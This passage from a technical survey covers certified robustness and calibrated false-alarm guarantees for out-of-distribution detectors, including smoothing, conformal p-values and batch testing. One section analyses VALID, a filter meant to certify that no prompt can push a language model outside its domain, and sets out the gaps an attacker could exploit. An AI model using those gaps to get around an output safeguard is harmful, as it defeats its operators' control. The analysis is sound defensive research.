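| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives the usual practice as 100,000 model calls per input, with an allowed failure probability of α = 0.001. Most of these calls are unnecessary for deciding only whether an input meets a given radius, because clear cases can be decided early. However, an ordinary confidence interval is invalid if sampling stops whenever the answer looks clear. If the answer is still unclear after all of α has been used for one interval, more calls can't resolve it.

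Voráček's remedy is a sequence of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. In one version, an imaginary gambler bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the true rate were $p$. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so if the gambler does so, we can rule out that value of $p$. For CIFAR-10 classification at a radius of 0.5, this method needed 531 calls on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2, it needed 2,130 versus 4,623.

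### Majority votes and abstaining

Smoothing can also certify a decision at a fixed threshold, for which ProoD had no useful bound. The detector flags or accepts each noisy copy of an image, and the majority result is the final decision. If it flags 90% of an outlier's copies, the decision can't change within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28\sigma$ of the outlier. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar images for which the detector flags most copies, and a user can measure it directly.

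Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, apply a similar idea to a pretrained classifier that may answer "uncertain". Suppose that 60% of an image's noisy copies come out as a cat, 30% as uncertain and 10% as a dog. The smoothed classifier provably keeps answering "cat" within

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.6) - \Phi^{-1}(0.3)\big) = 0.39\sigma.$$

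A user who cares only about confident mistakes can count the uncertain copies as harmless. The answer then stays "cat" or "uncertain" within a radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \Phi^{-1}(0.1)) = 1.28\sigma$.

Allowing the model to answer "uncertain" brought only a small gain on real images. Däubener and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, with a denoiser in front of it and σ = 0.5, using 10,000 copies per image to save time. Ordinary smoothing certified 50.2% of test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.4. Counting "uncertain" as harmless raised this to 50.6%, and requiring a confident correct answer everywhere within that radius lowered it to 49.4%.

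These figures are for familiar images, but the first formula also applies to an outlier when "uncertain" is the system's most common answer on its noisy copies. If the system labels 80% of the copies "uncertain" and 15% "cat", it provably keeps abstaining under any perturbation smaller than 0.94σ.

### DISTRO's denoiser and its certificate

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* introduced DISTRO, a detector that combines ProoD's classifier and certified discriminator with a diffusion denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISTRO adds noise to the image, removes it in a single step and passes the result to the classifier. Further steps would let the denoiser fill in missing details, and so effectively determine what the image shows. The discriminator still receives the original image.

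The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, averaged over eight outlier sets, two of which are pure noise. Attacks and the interval guarantee allow changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. The last column gives the results that the paper presents as guaranteed for Euclidean changes, using smoothing with σ = 0.12.

| Detector | Unaltered outliers | Under attack | Guaranteed by interval bounds | Reported as guaranteed by smoothing |
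|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0.0% | 46.9% |
| ATOM | 98.8% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| ProoD | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% | 52.4% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 89.0% |

DISTRO did much better than ProoD under attack, but its interval guarantee was no higher because it comes from the discriminator. Miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate follow the same pattern. Attacks raised DISTRO's miss rate from 5.3% to 34.6%, far below ProoD's 86.5%, but the guaranteed upper limit was still 100%.

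DISTRO's advantage under attack was also smaller in a fairer comparison, where every method used the same architecture. Its AUROC under attack was 71.7%, compared with 64.6% for ProoD. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, the figures were 51.9% and 49.2%. According to the paper, standard attacks become much less effective partly because the denoiser's random noise makes gradients less reliable, so a better attack might narrow the gap further.

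The denoiser most clearly improved classification. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. DISTRO's accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 95.5%. Placing a denoiser in front of the outlier-exposure classifier, without any discriminator, gave 73.0% accuracy under attack.

The smoothing column rests on a theorem about the smoothed classifier's highest class probability, $p$. If $p > 1/2$, this probability stays below

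$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for any move shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The theorem is correct but loose. It multiplies the maximum move by a limit on how steeply a smoothed score can rise, and that limit is twice as high as it needs to be for scores between 0 and 1. At $p = 0.6$ the maximum move is 0.25σ and the theorem's bound is 0.80, compared with 0.69 from the Neyman–Pearson argument. Once $p$ is above about 0.66, the theorem's bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

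The condition $p > 1/2$ causes a more serious problem. A good detector gives most outliers low confidence, so the theorem gives no bound for them. The experiments nevertheless give every input with $p \le 1/2$ a score of zero, which treats these outliers as if no attack could make them look familiar. By the Neyman–Pearson bound, a perturbation of size $\sigma$ could raise an outlier's $p$ from 0.5 to 0.84.

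The radius also varies by input. At $p = 0.51$ and σ = 0.12 it is only 0.003, and the reported AUROC includes inputs with any radius above zero. Familiar images also receive the upper bound as their score, although a worst-case comparison should use their actual scores. Since the bound rises with $p$, it ranks the certified inputs exactly as $p$ does. The last column therefore mainly measures how well smoothed confidence separates unattacked inputs, and isn't a lower bound on the AUROC under attack.

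ATOM's results show how misleading the column can be. Smoothing certified none of ATOM's CIFAR-10 classifications, yet the reported guarantee was 97.2%. For a retrained ATOM network, the paper also lists an interval guarantee of 97.6% beside an AUROC of 62.8% under attack. The two figures can't both be right, because a guaranteed AUROC can't exceed the AUROC measured under an attack of the same size.

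Smoothing can give DISTRO's classifier a valid certificate, because the bound $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$ holds for any $p$. One would fix $r$, apply the bound to every outlier, and compare the results with the actual smoothed scores of the familiar images.

### Median smoothing and ROSS

Many detectors use scores with no fixed range, such as the largest logit or the energy score. Averaging these scores over noisy copies of the input doesn't give a certificate, because a few enormous scores could change the average by any amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in object detectors, which predict numbers as well as labels, by replacing the average with the median.

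Suppose an attack moves an outlier by $r = \sigma$, and let $t$ be the score that 84.1% of the outlier's noisy copies stay below before the attack. The attack can raise the share of copies above $t$ from 15.9% to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.159) + 1) = 50\%$, so the new median can't be higher than $t$. In general, the median after a move of $r$ is at most the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the scores before it. For $r = 2\sigma$ this is the 97.7th percentile, and estimating such a high percentile takes many copies.

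For ROSS, Stoica and colleagues take the median score of the 25 noisy copies and measure instability by the typical distance, $m$, of the copies' scores from that median. The network can be any pretrained classifier. If $S$ is the median score and $S_5$ is the value that 5% of familiar validation images fall below, the final score is

$$\min(S_5, S) + \max(0,\, S - S_5)\left(1 + \frac{0.05}{m}\right).$$

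The second term raises the scores of stable inputs, but only above $S_5$. A threshold of $S_5$, which gives a false alarm rate of about 5%, therefore flags exactly the same inputs as it would with the median alone. The second term makes a difference only at higher thresholds.

Stoica and colleagues attacked outliers to raise the outliers' scores. The table shows the average AUROC over six outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. The fDBD score is based on how close an input's features are to the boundaries between classes.

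| Detector | Changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Softmax confidence with ROSS | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| fDBD with PRO | 74.9% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, the best ROSS detector fell to 44.7% at the largest change, worse than chance but far above the 5.7% for softmax confidence.

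The noise level affects how much ROSS gains under attack and how much it loses without one. These CIFAR-10 results use GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities.

| Noise level σ | AUROC without an attack | AUROC with changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

None of this is a certificate, and a certificate based on 25 copies would have only a tiny radius. The highest of 25 scores lies above the 75.9th percentile with 99.9% probability, which certifies the median for perturbations of up to 0.70σ. If the noise of 0.1 is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the pixel values, this distance is 0.07. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by a third of one brightness level, while the strongest attack in the tests changed each value by up to eight levels. A certificate for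 the full ROSS score would also need a lower bound on $m$, since the score divides by it.

The attacks may not have been the strongest available, because they followed the gradient of the underlying score rather than that of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS directly by averaging gradients over the noise, and this attack was about three AUROC points weaker. But they report this for only one setting, with five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255.

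ROSS takes much less computation than a certificate. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, so the time per CIFAR-10 image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. When Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS and the plain median on ImageNet without attacks, both had an average AUROC of 84.2%, so the instability bonus did not improve the average.

### Scores that are distances

For a smoothed score $H(x)$, the quantity $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(H(x))$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it can't change by more than the distance the input moves. A network can instead be built to have this property. It then needs no noisy copies of the input, and its certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability. But this requires training such a network, so the approach doesn't certify an existing pretrained model.

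The detector in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* estimates the distance from an input to the edge of the region that P_in occupies, with positive values inside and negative values outside. If an outlier scores −0.5 and the threshold is 0, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can get it accepted. This guarantee holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, because it depends only on the network being 1-Lipschitz.

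Training needs no collected outliers. It starts with images of random pixel values and moves them towards the current estimate of the edge of P_in's region, so the network learns to separate familiar images from increasingly close artificial ones. The ideal network provably recovers the signed distance up to a small constant, but the proof assumes that the artificial outliers fill all the space outside the region except for a narrow gap, which no finite sample can do when an image has thousands of pixel values.

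In the tests, each detector learned one class of a dataset and treated the other nine as outliers. The certified AUROC holds even if an attacker moves both familiar images and outliers by up to the stated Euclidean distance.

| Largest move | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 53.1% |
| 16/255 | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

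If only outliers can move, the guarantee for a given distance is the one in the table for half that distance. For moves of up to 72/255 it is 78.4% on digits. (The published formula shifts the scores in the wrong direction, which would make the AUROC rise with the size of the attack, but the published results fall as they should.)

The averages combine very different results for individual digits. At 72/255, the certified AUROC was 96.2% when the familiar digit was 0 or 1, but only 14.1% when it was 2.

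On CIFAR-10, the detector hardly worked even without an attack, so there was little to certify. Two older one-class methods averaged 64.8%. A detector trained on cats had an AUROC of barely 55% against dogs. The paper attributes this to measuring distance between raw pixel values, which is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things. Two photographs of the same cat in different positions can be further apart than photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose.

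### Certifying a language model's answers

A company may use a general language model for one narrow task, such as answering health questions, and want to make sure no prompt can get it to explain tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of such an answer. The outliers here are the model's outputs, and the bound holds for every prompt, not just for small changes to a particular one.

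Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the intended domain. Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the large model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $G(y)$ be the guide's probability for the same answer, computed without the prompt. For an answer of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the system generates $y$ with the large model and returns it only if

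$$L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y).$$

Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. The probability $M(y\mid x)$ that the whole system returns $y$ therefore satisfies

$$M(y\mid x) \le T\, 2^{kN}\, G(y).$$

In any one attempt, the system can't return $y$ if $y$ fails the test. If $y$ passes, the large model produces it with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up the $T$ attempts gives the bound. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't loosen the bound by changing the prompt.

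The bound's tightness depends on the guide and the length of the answer. The limits below are for $k = 4$ and one attempt.

| Guide's average probability per token | 3 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 1/20 | 51% | 1.2% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1/1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸⁰ |

The first row shows the result we want for good answers. If a forbidden answer resembles the domain's text so closely that the guide also gives it 1/10 per token, the certificate offers no protection. A short forbidden answer is hard to rule out even when the guide gives it a lower probability.

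Emde and colleagues tested three domains: Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. The medical system combined Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with a guide of 184 million parameters. Its forbidden examples were answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography. The forbidden texts in the Shakespeare test included an old Bible translation because its language is similar to Shakespeare's.

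With $k$ set to refuse 10% of good answers, at least 95% of the forbidden texts in each domain had a bound below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, the bound for the median forbidden answer was about $10^{24}$ times lower than the probability the large model gave it under an ordinary prompt.

Certification requires rejecting more good answers than detection alone. At the setting that best separated the two kinds of medical answer, the system rejected 99% of forbidden answers and 1% of good ones. To get the bound below $10^{-5}$ for every forbidden answer in the test set, it had to reject 15% of good answers, because the least favourable forbidden answer determines $k$.

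Emde and colleagues also measured how certification affects performance on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct if the large model chose the right option and the filter accepted the full reference answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$. More attempts can reduce refusals, and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. Using the guide alone would avoid the filter, but the guide gives much worse answers than the combined system.

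The bound applies to each exact answer separately, so bounding the chance of any forbidden answer requires adding up the limits for all of them. An explanation of tax fraud has an enormous number of possible wordings. If there are $10^{12}$ of them and each has a limit of $10^{-10}$, the limits add up to 100, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues point out that the sum is intractable and instead use the largest limit in a test set, but forbidden answers outside that set may have higher limits.

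The suggested limit is about $10^{-9}$ for a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer from a test set per year. At about 315 million requests a year, this limit allows at most 0.3 occurrences of any single answer, but up to 315 occurrences across a set of 1,000 answers.

Because the guide doesn't see the prompt, it also lets some bad answers through. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to a question about filing taxes, so the guide may let a tax chatbot give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the question's subject in its answer, so that the guide might detect it. This wouldn't help with wrong answers inside the domain, since a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

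## What does a guaranteed false alarm rate promise?

Bounding the false alarm rate doesn't limit the miss rate, but it is much easier than certifying a detector against an attacker. It works with any pretrained model, takes one model call per input, and needs only a set of familiar inputs that weren't used in training.

### From a score to a p-value

The bound comes from ranking a new input's score among the scores of a calibration set $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a number between 0 and 1:

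$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s$ is the detector's score and # counts the calibration inputs that score as low as $x$ or lower. The detector flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images and α is 0.05. The detector flags a new image if at most four calibration images score as low or lower, which puts the new image among the five lowest of the 100 scores. If the new image is familiar and all 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new image is equally likely to have any rank. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%, and ties can only lower it.

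With $n$ calibration images, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. A detector with α = 0.05 and 18 calibration images can therefore never flag anything, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration images. These images must also be new to the model. A classifier is usually more confident on images it was trained on, so using them for calibration would set the confidence threshold too high and cause too many false alarms.

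### The rate for one calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but each user has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds its detector on it. If the calibration set contains too few strange images, the company will get too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set.

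We can calculate how large this error is likely to be. If scores are continuous, we can replace each one by the share of P_in that scores lower, which turns the calibration scores into $n$ independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The detector's true false alarm rate is then the $\ell$-th smallest draw, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. This rate follows a Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) distribution, which gives the following results for α = 0.05.

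| Calibration images | Distribution of the true false alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 28% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 8% |
| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9500) | 0.2 points | below 0.01% |

The relative error depends on how many calibration images lie below the threshold, so low false alarm rates need larger calibration sets. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration images and a target of 1%, the true rate could easily exceed 1.5%.

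A user who wants a guarantee for their particular calibration set can choose a lower threshold. To be 90% sure that the true false alarm rate is at most 5%, a user with 999 calibration images would set the threshold at the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th. With 99 images, the threshold has to be the second lowest score instead of the fifth, so the detector will miss more outliers.

This calculation assumes that the user fixes α in advance. Bates and colleagues also provide adjusted p-values that are valid for every α at once, with a probability the user chooses. With 1,000 calibration images and a probability of 90%, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. An older method, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value and would raise the lowest one to about 0.04. This difference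 matters because outliers should have the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues put the DKW figure above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.04.

### Correcting benchmark scores

Published detection scores are also uncertain because they depend on a limited number of familiar test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024), by Novello, Dalmau and Andéol, proposes correcting benchmark scores for this uncertainty.

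One simple correction uses the DKW inequality. It says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured false alarm rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate at every threshold, where $n$ is the number of familiar test images. The AUROC is one minus the average false alarm rate that results from setting the threshold at each outlier's score in turn. Its error therefore can't exceed the same amount, and subtracting this amount gives a lower limit.

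With δ = 10%, the correction is 1.2 percentage points for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 3.9 points for 1,000 images. An AUROC of 93.3% measured on all 10,000 images would drop to 92.1%. Outlier exposure's gain of 0.3 points for a CIFAR-100 classifier is smaller than the correction. However, two detectors tested on the same images share much of their sampling error, so the difference between their scores can be more accurate than either score. The correction treats the outlier test set as fixed, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from having few outliers or choosing unrepresentative ones.

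### Testing many inputs at once

A 5% false alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms among 1,000 familiar inputs, no matter how rare outliers are. Someone who has to check every flag by hand may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar. The share counts as zero if the detector flags nothing.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate by adapting the cutoff to the number of flags. For $m$ new inputs, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th p-value is at most $r\alpha/m$, and flags those $r$ inputs. We would expect at most about $r\alpha$ familiar inputs to have p-values that low by chance, which is a share $\alpha$ of the $r$ flags.

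The standard proof assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over calibration sets, because this dependence moves all the p-values in the same direction. However, Fisher's method for testing whether a batch contains any outliers fails. With a target error of 5% and three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, its actual error is about 20.5% when both sets are large.

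Controlling false discoveries can require a large calibration set. With 1,000 new inputs, α = 10% and 99 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The procedure then flags either no inputs or at least 100. With 999 calibration images, it can flag as few as ten.

Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven standard outlier datasets with an isolation forest, a detector that scores inputs by how easily random splits of the data isolate them. One test input in ten was an outlier, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. They used a version of the procedure that estimates how many inputs are familiar and relaxes the cutoff accordingly, and they prove that this version is also valid. The table shows five of the datasets. The 90th percentile is the false discovery rate that one user in ten would exceed.

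| Dataset | False discovery rate, 90th percentile | Detection rate | False discovery rate with adjusted p-values, 90th percentile | Detection rate with adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

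On Shuttle, the adjusted p-values gave nearly every user the intended false discovery rate and barely lowered the detection rate. On Digits, they reduced the detection rate from 41.7% to 9.6%. On ALOI, the detector met its target with either kind of p-value but caught almost no outliers.

A detector can also learn from the new inputs without losing the guarantee. The training procedure has to receive the calibration images and the new inputs as one unlabelled pool, so that it can't treat familiar inputs from the two groups differently. AdaDetect (Marandon, Lei, Mary and Roquain, 2024) uses this idea to control the false discovery rate.

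A network trained to distinguish the pool from a separate set of familiar images estimates the ratio of $p_{in}$ to a mixture of $p_{in}$ and the real $p_{out}$. This ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so the pool provides the information about $P_{out}$ that the designer lacks. But the network can learn the ratio only if the pool contains enough outliers, so the method doesn't help with a single strange input.

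### A goodness-of-fit test with calibrated false alarms

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) apply calibration to a new kind of score in *The Signal in the Noise*. They train a continuous normalising flow, a network that reversibly turns random noise into images. An ideal flow, run in reverse, turns each familiar CIFAR-10 image into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from N(0,1).

The detector checks whether the numbers from a single image follow the bell curve and whether they are unrelated to one another. For the second check, it measures how uneven their frequency spectrum is, since neighbouring numbers that vary together make some frequencies stronger than others. It ranks both results against one half of the calibration set and takes the more unusual rank as the score. It uses the other half to set the threshold.

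Bomatter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole calibration set. With 5,000 images, the number they reserved for validation, and α and δ both set to 5%, this bound is 19.6%. That is much weaker than necessary. Once the first half of the calibration set has fixed the score, the 2,500 images in the other half can supply ordinary conformal p-values. The average false alarm rate is then at most 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points if ties are rare. In their test on CIFAR-10 images, the measured rate was in fact close to the target.

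The AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 94.6% against house numbers but only 67.1% against celebrity faces. The density estimated by the same flow had an AUROC of 10.5% against house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's resolution because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would have blurred them and made the two sets easy to tell apart. They report that an earlier detector's AUROC on this pair fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when its developers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images.

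The false alarm guarantee is the same for house numbers and faces. An inaccurate flow can make the detector miss more outliers, but calibration still controls false alarms. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control the miss rate without assumptions about how P_out relates to P_in.

### A valid detector can miss almost everything

Even random flagging meets the guarantee, and calibration can't raise the detection rate above the false alarm rate plus TV.

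A test can be valid and still have nothing to detect. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use conformal p-values to test whether a language model has memorised a passage from its training data. They calibrate the test on similar passages that the model can't have seen, and count a passage as memorised only if the model is unusually likely to generate it. But if the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model repeats seen and unseen passages equally often. The threshold is then so high that the test finds no memorisation. This is the right result for that prompt, but the model may still have memorised some passages.

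An attacker can also make a working detector miss almost all outliers without affecting its false alarm rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this by moving each outlier's features towards the nearest familiar example. The detector compared inputs with stored familiar examples and with a growing collection of suspected outliers. Its target false alarm rate was 10%, split equally between the two checks. The table shows averages over twelve combinations of network and data, with outliers making up 5% or 10% of the inputs.

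| Distance moved towards the nearest familiar example | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The detector had lost most of its ability to detect outliers by the time they moved a quarter of the way. False alarms fell slightly because the detector stopped collecting suspected outliers, so only the first check, with its 5% target, still raised flags. At the strongest settings, the detector flagged a smaller share of outliers than of familiar inputs, so random flagging would have worked better. The attack probably placed the outliers so close to known examples that they looked more typical than most real familiar inputs.

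This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single-author preprint from July 2026 with no sign of peer review, and the author promised to release the code only once the paper is accepted. The attack also changed the features directly, and the preprint doesn't show that an attacker could produce the same features by altering an image.

### When the familiar inputs change

The guarantee also fails if later familiar inputs come from a different source than the calibration set. In the preprint's experiments, detectors calibrated on training data had an average false alarm rate of 19.4% instead of the intended 10%. The preprint attributes this to a shift between the training and test data. Overfitting could also have contributed for networks trained on the calibration images, because a network's outputs usually differ between its training images and new ones.

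One remedy is to recalibrate on incoming inputs, which are unlabelled and may include outliers. If at most a share $\pi$ are outliers, familiar inputs make up at least $1-\pi$ of the stream. A detector that flags a share $f$ of the stream therefore has a false alarm rate of at most $f/(1-\pi)$, so flagging no more than $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of the stream keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$.

The preprint's method estimates $\pi$ from the p-values and adds a safety margin. In 1,695 test runs with a clear shift in the data, false alarms averaged 4.2%, against a target of 10%. The method typically caught about two thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled data. But the estimate of $\pi$ can be too low if many outliers look like familiar inputs. The user can avoid this risk by assuming a maximum value for $\pi$, but the guarantee then depends on that maximum being correct.

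Some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Suppose outliers make up 5% of the stream and look exactly like the strangest 10% of familiar inputs. Inputs that look this strange then make up 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5% of the stream. The same stream could also occur with no outliers if the familiar inputs had become stranger.

In that second case, a detector with a false alarm rate of at most 10% can flag only 10% of the stream, which is at most 69% of the strange inputs. Since it can't tell the two cases apart, it also catches at most 69% of the outliers in the first case. With labels, a user could flag all the strange inputs and catch every outlier at the same false alarm rate of 10%. In general, the limit on the detection rate is

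$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

The preprint claims that this limit explains why detection collapsed when outliers resembled familiar inputs. But for the shares of outliers in that test, the limit is 69% or 53%, far above the measured 0.4%. A different detector might have done much better, for example by also flagging inputs that are unusually close to a known example.

### Bounding the miss rate for one source of outliers

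We can bound the miss rate for a particular source of outliers if we have samples from it. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold catches all 1,000 randomly sampled house numbers. If its true miss rate were $q$, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{1000}$. That chance is below 5% for any $q$ above 0.3%, so 0.3% is an upper limit on the miss rate for house numbers with 95% confidence.

When the detector misses $k$ of $m$ test outliers, the upper limit on its miss rate is the value of $q$ at which the binomial probability of $k$ or fewer misses is exactly 5%. With 50 misses among 1,000 house numbers, the measured miss rate is 5% and the upper limit is 6.3%. This is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. Cooper and colleagues use the two-sided version to show the uncertainty in how often a language model reproduces a passage.

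The calculation requires independent outliers that weren't used to choose the detector or its threshold. A thousand consecutive frames from one video aren't independent, because a detector that misses one frame will probably miss the next one too.

Even a very tight limit applies only to the source that supplied the outliers. If a detector has a miss rate $M$ on one out-distribution, its miss rate $M'$ on another satisfies

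$$M' \le M + \mathrm{TV}(P_{out}, P'_{out}),$$

because "the detector accepts the input" is a single event whose probability can't differ between the two by more than their TV. A user who knew that future outliers would come from a source within 0.02 of the house numbers could add two percentage points to the limit. Usually, though, the user has no samples from the future source and can't estimate this distance, which may be close to 1. The separate network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on OpenImages, for example, caught practically all new photographs from that collection but missed most CIFAR-100 images.

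## Does seeing many inputs overcome the limit?

The limit set by total variation applies to a decision about one input. When a camera breaks or a website attracts different visitors, many inputs come from the new source, and a detector can test them together. Weak evidence from each input can then add up to strong evidence about the batch.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose $n$ independent inputs all come from P_in or all come from P_out. The likelihood ratio of the batch is the product of the individual ratios. For N(0,1) and N(0.5,1), this product depends only on the average of the inputs, so the best detector flags the batch when the average is above some cutoff. The two possible centres of the average stay 0.5 apart, but its standard deviation shrinks to $1/\sqrt n$. The TV between the two kinds of batch is therefore

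$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{4}\right) - 1.$$

| Inputs in the batch | TV | Lowest error at equal frequencies | Best AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40.1% | 0.638 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 30.9% | 0.760 | 26.0% |
| 25 | 0.79 | 10.6% | 0.961 | 80.4% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9998 | over 99.9% |

For other distributions, the TV of a single input doesn't determine the TV of a batch. The squared Hellinger distance is more useful:

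$$H^2 = \int \left(\sqrt{p_{in}(x)} - \sqrt{p_{out}(x)}\right)^2 dx = 2 - 2\rho, \qquad \rho = \int \sqrt{p_{in}(x)\,p_{out}(x)}\,dx.$$

With $n$ independent inputs, the overlap $\rho$ becomes $\rho^n$, and TV satisfies

$$1 - \rho^n \le \mathrm{TV}_n \le \sqrt{1 - \rho^{2n}}.$$

TV therefore approaches 1 once $\rho^n$ is small, which takes a number of inputs proportional to $1/H^2$. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) states that keeping the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate to at most 10% requires $1/H^2$ inputs, up to a constant factor. For the two bell curves, $1/H^2$ is about 16, and the exact number of inputs needed is 44.

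Since $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le H^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$, a detector can need very different batch sizes for two pairs of distributions with the same TV. Suppose outliers look exactly like familiar inputs, except that 10% of outliers carry a mark that familiar inputs never have. TV is 0.1, and 22 inputs are enough because 22 outliers include at least one with the mark 90% of the time. Suppose instead that each input is a coin toss that comes up heads 45% of the time for one source and 55% for the other. TV is again 0.1, but the detector needs about 270 tosses.

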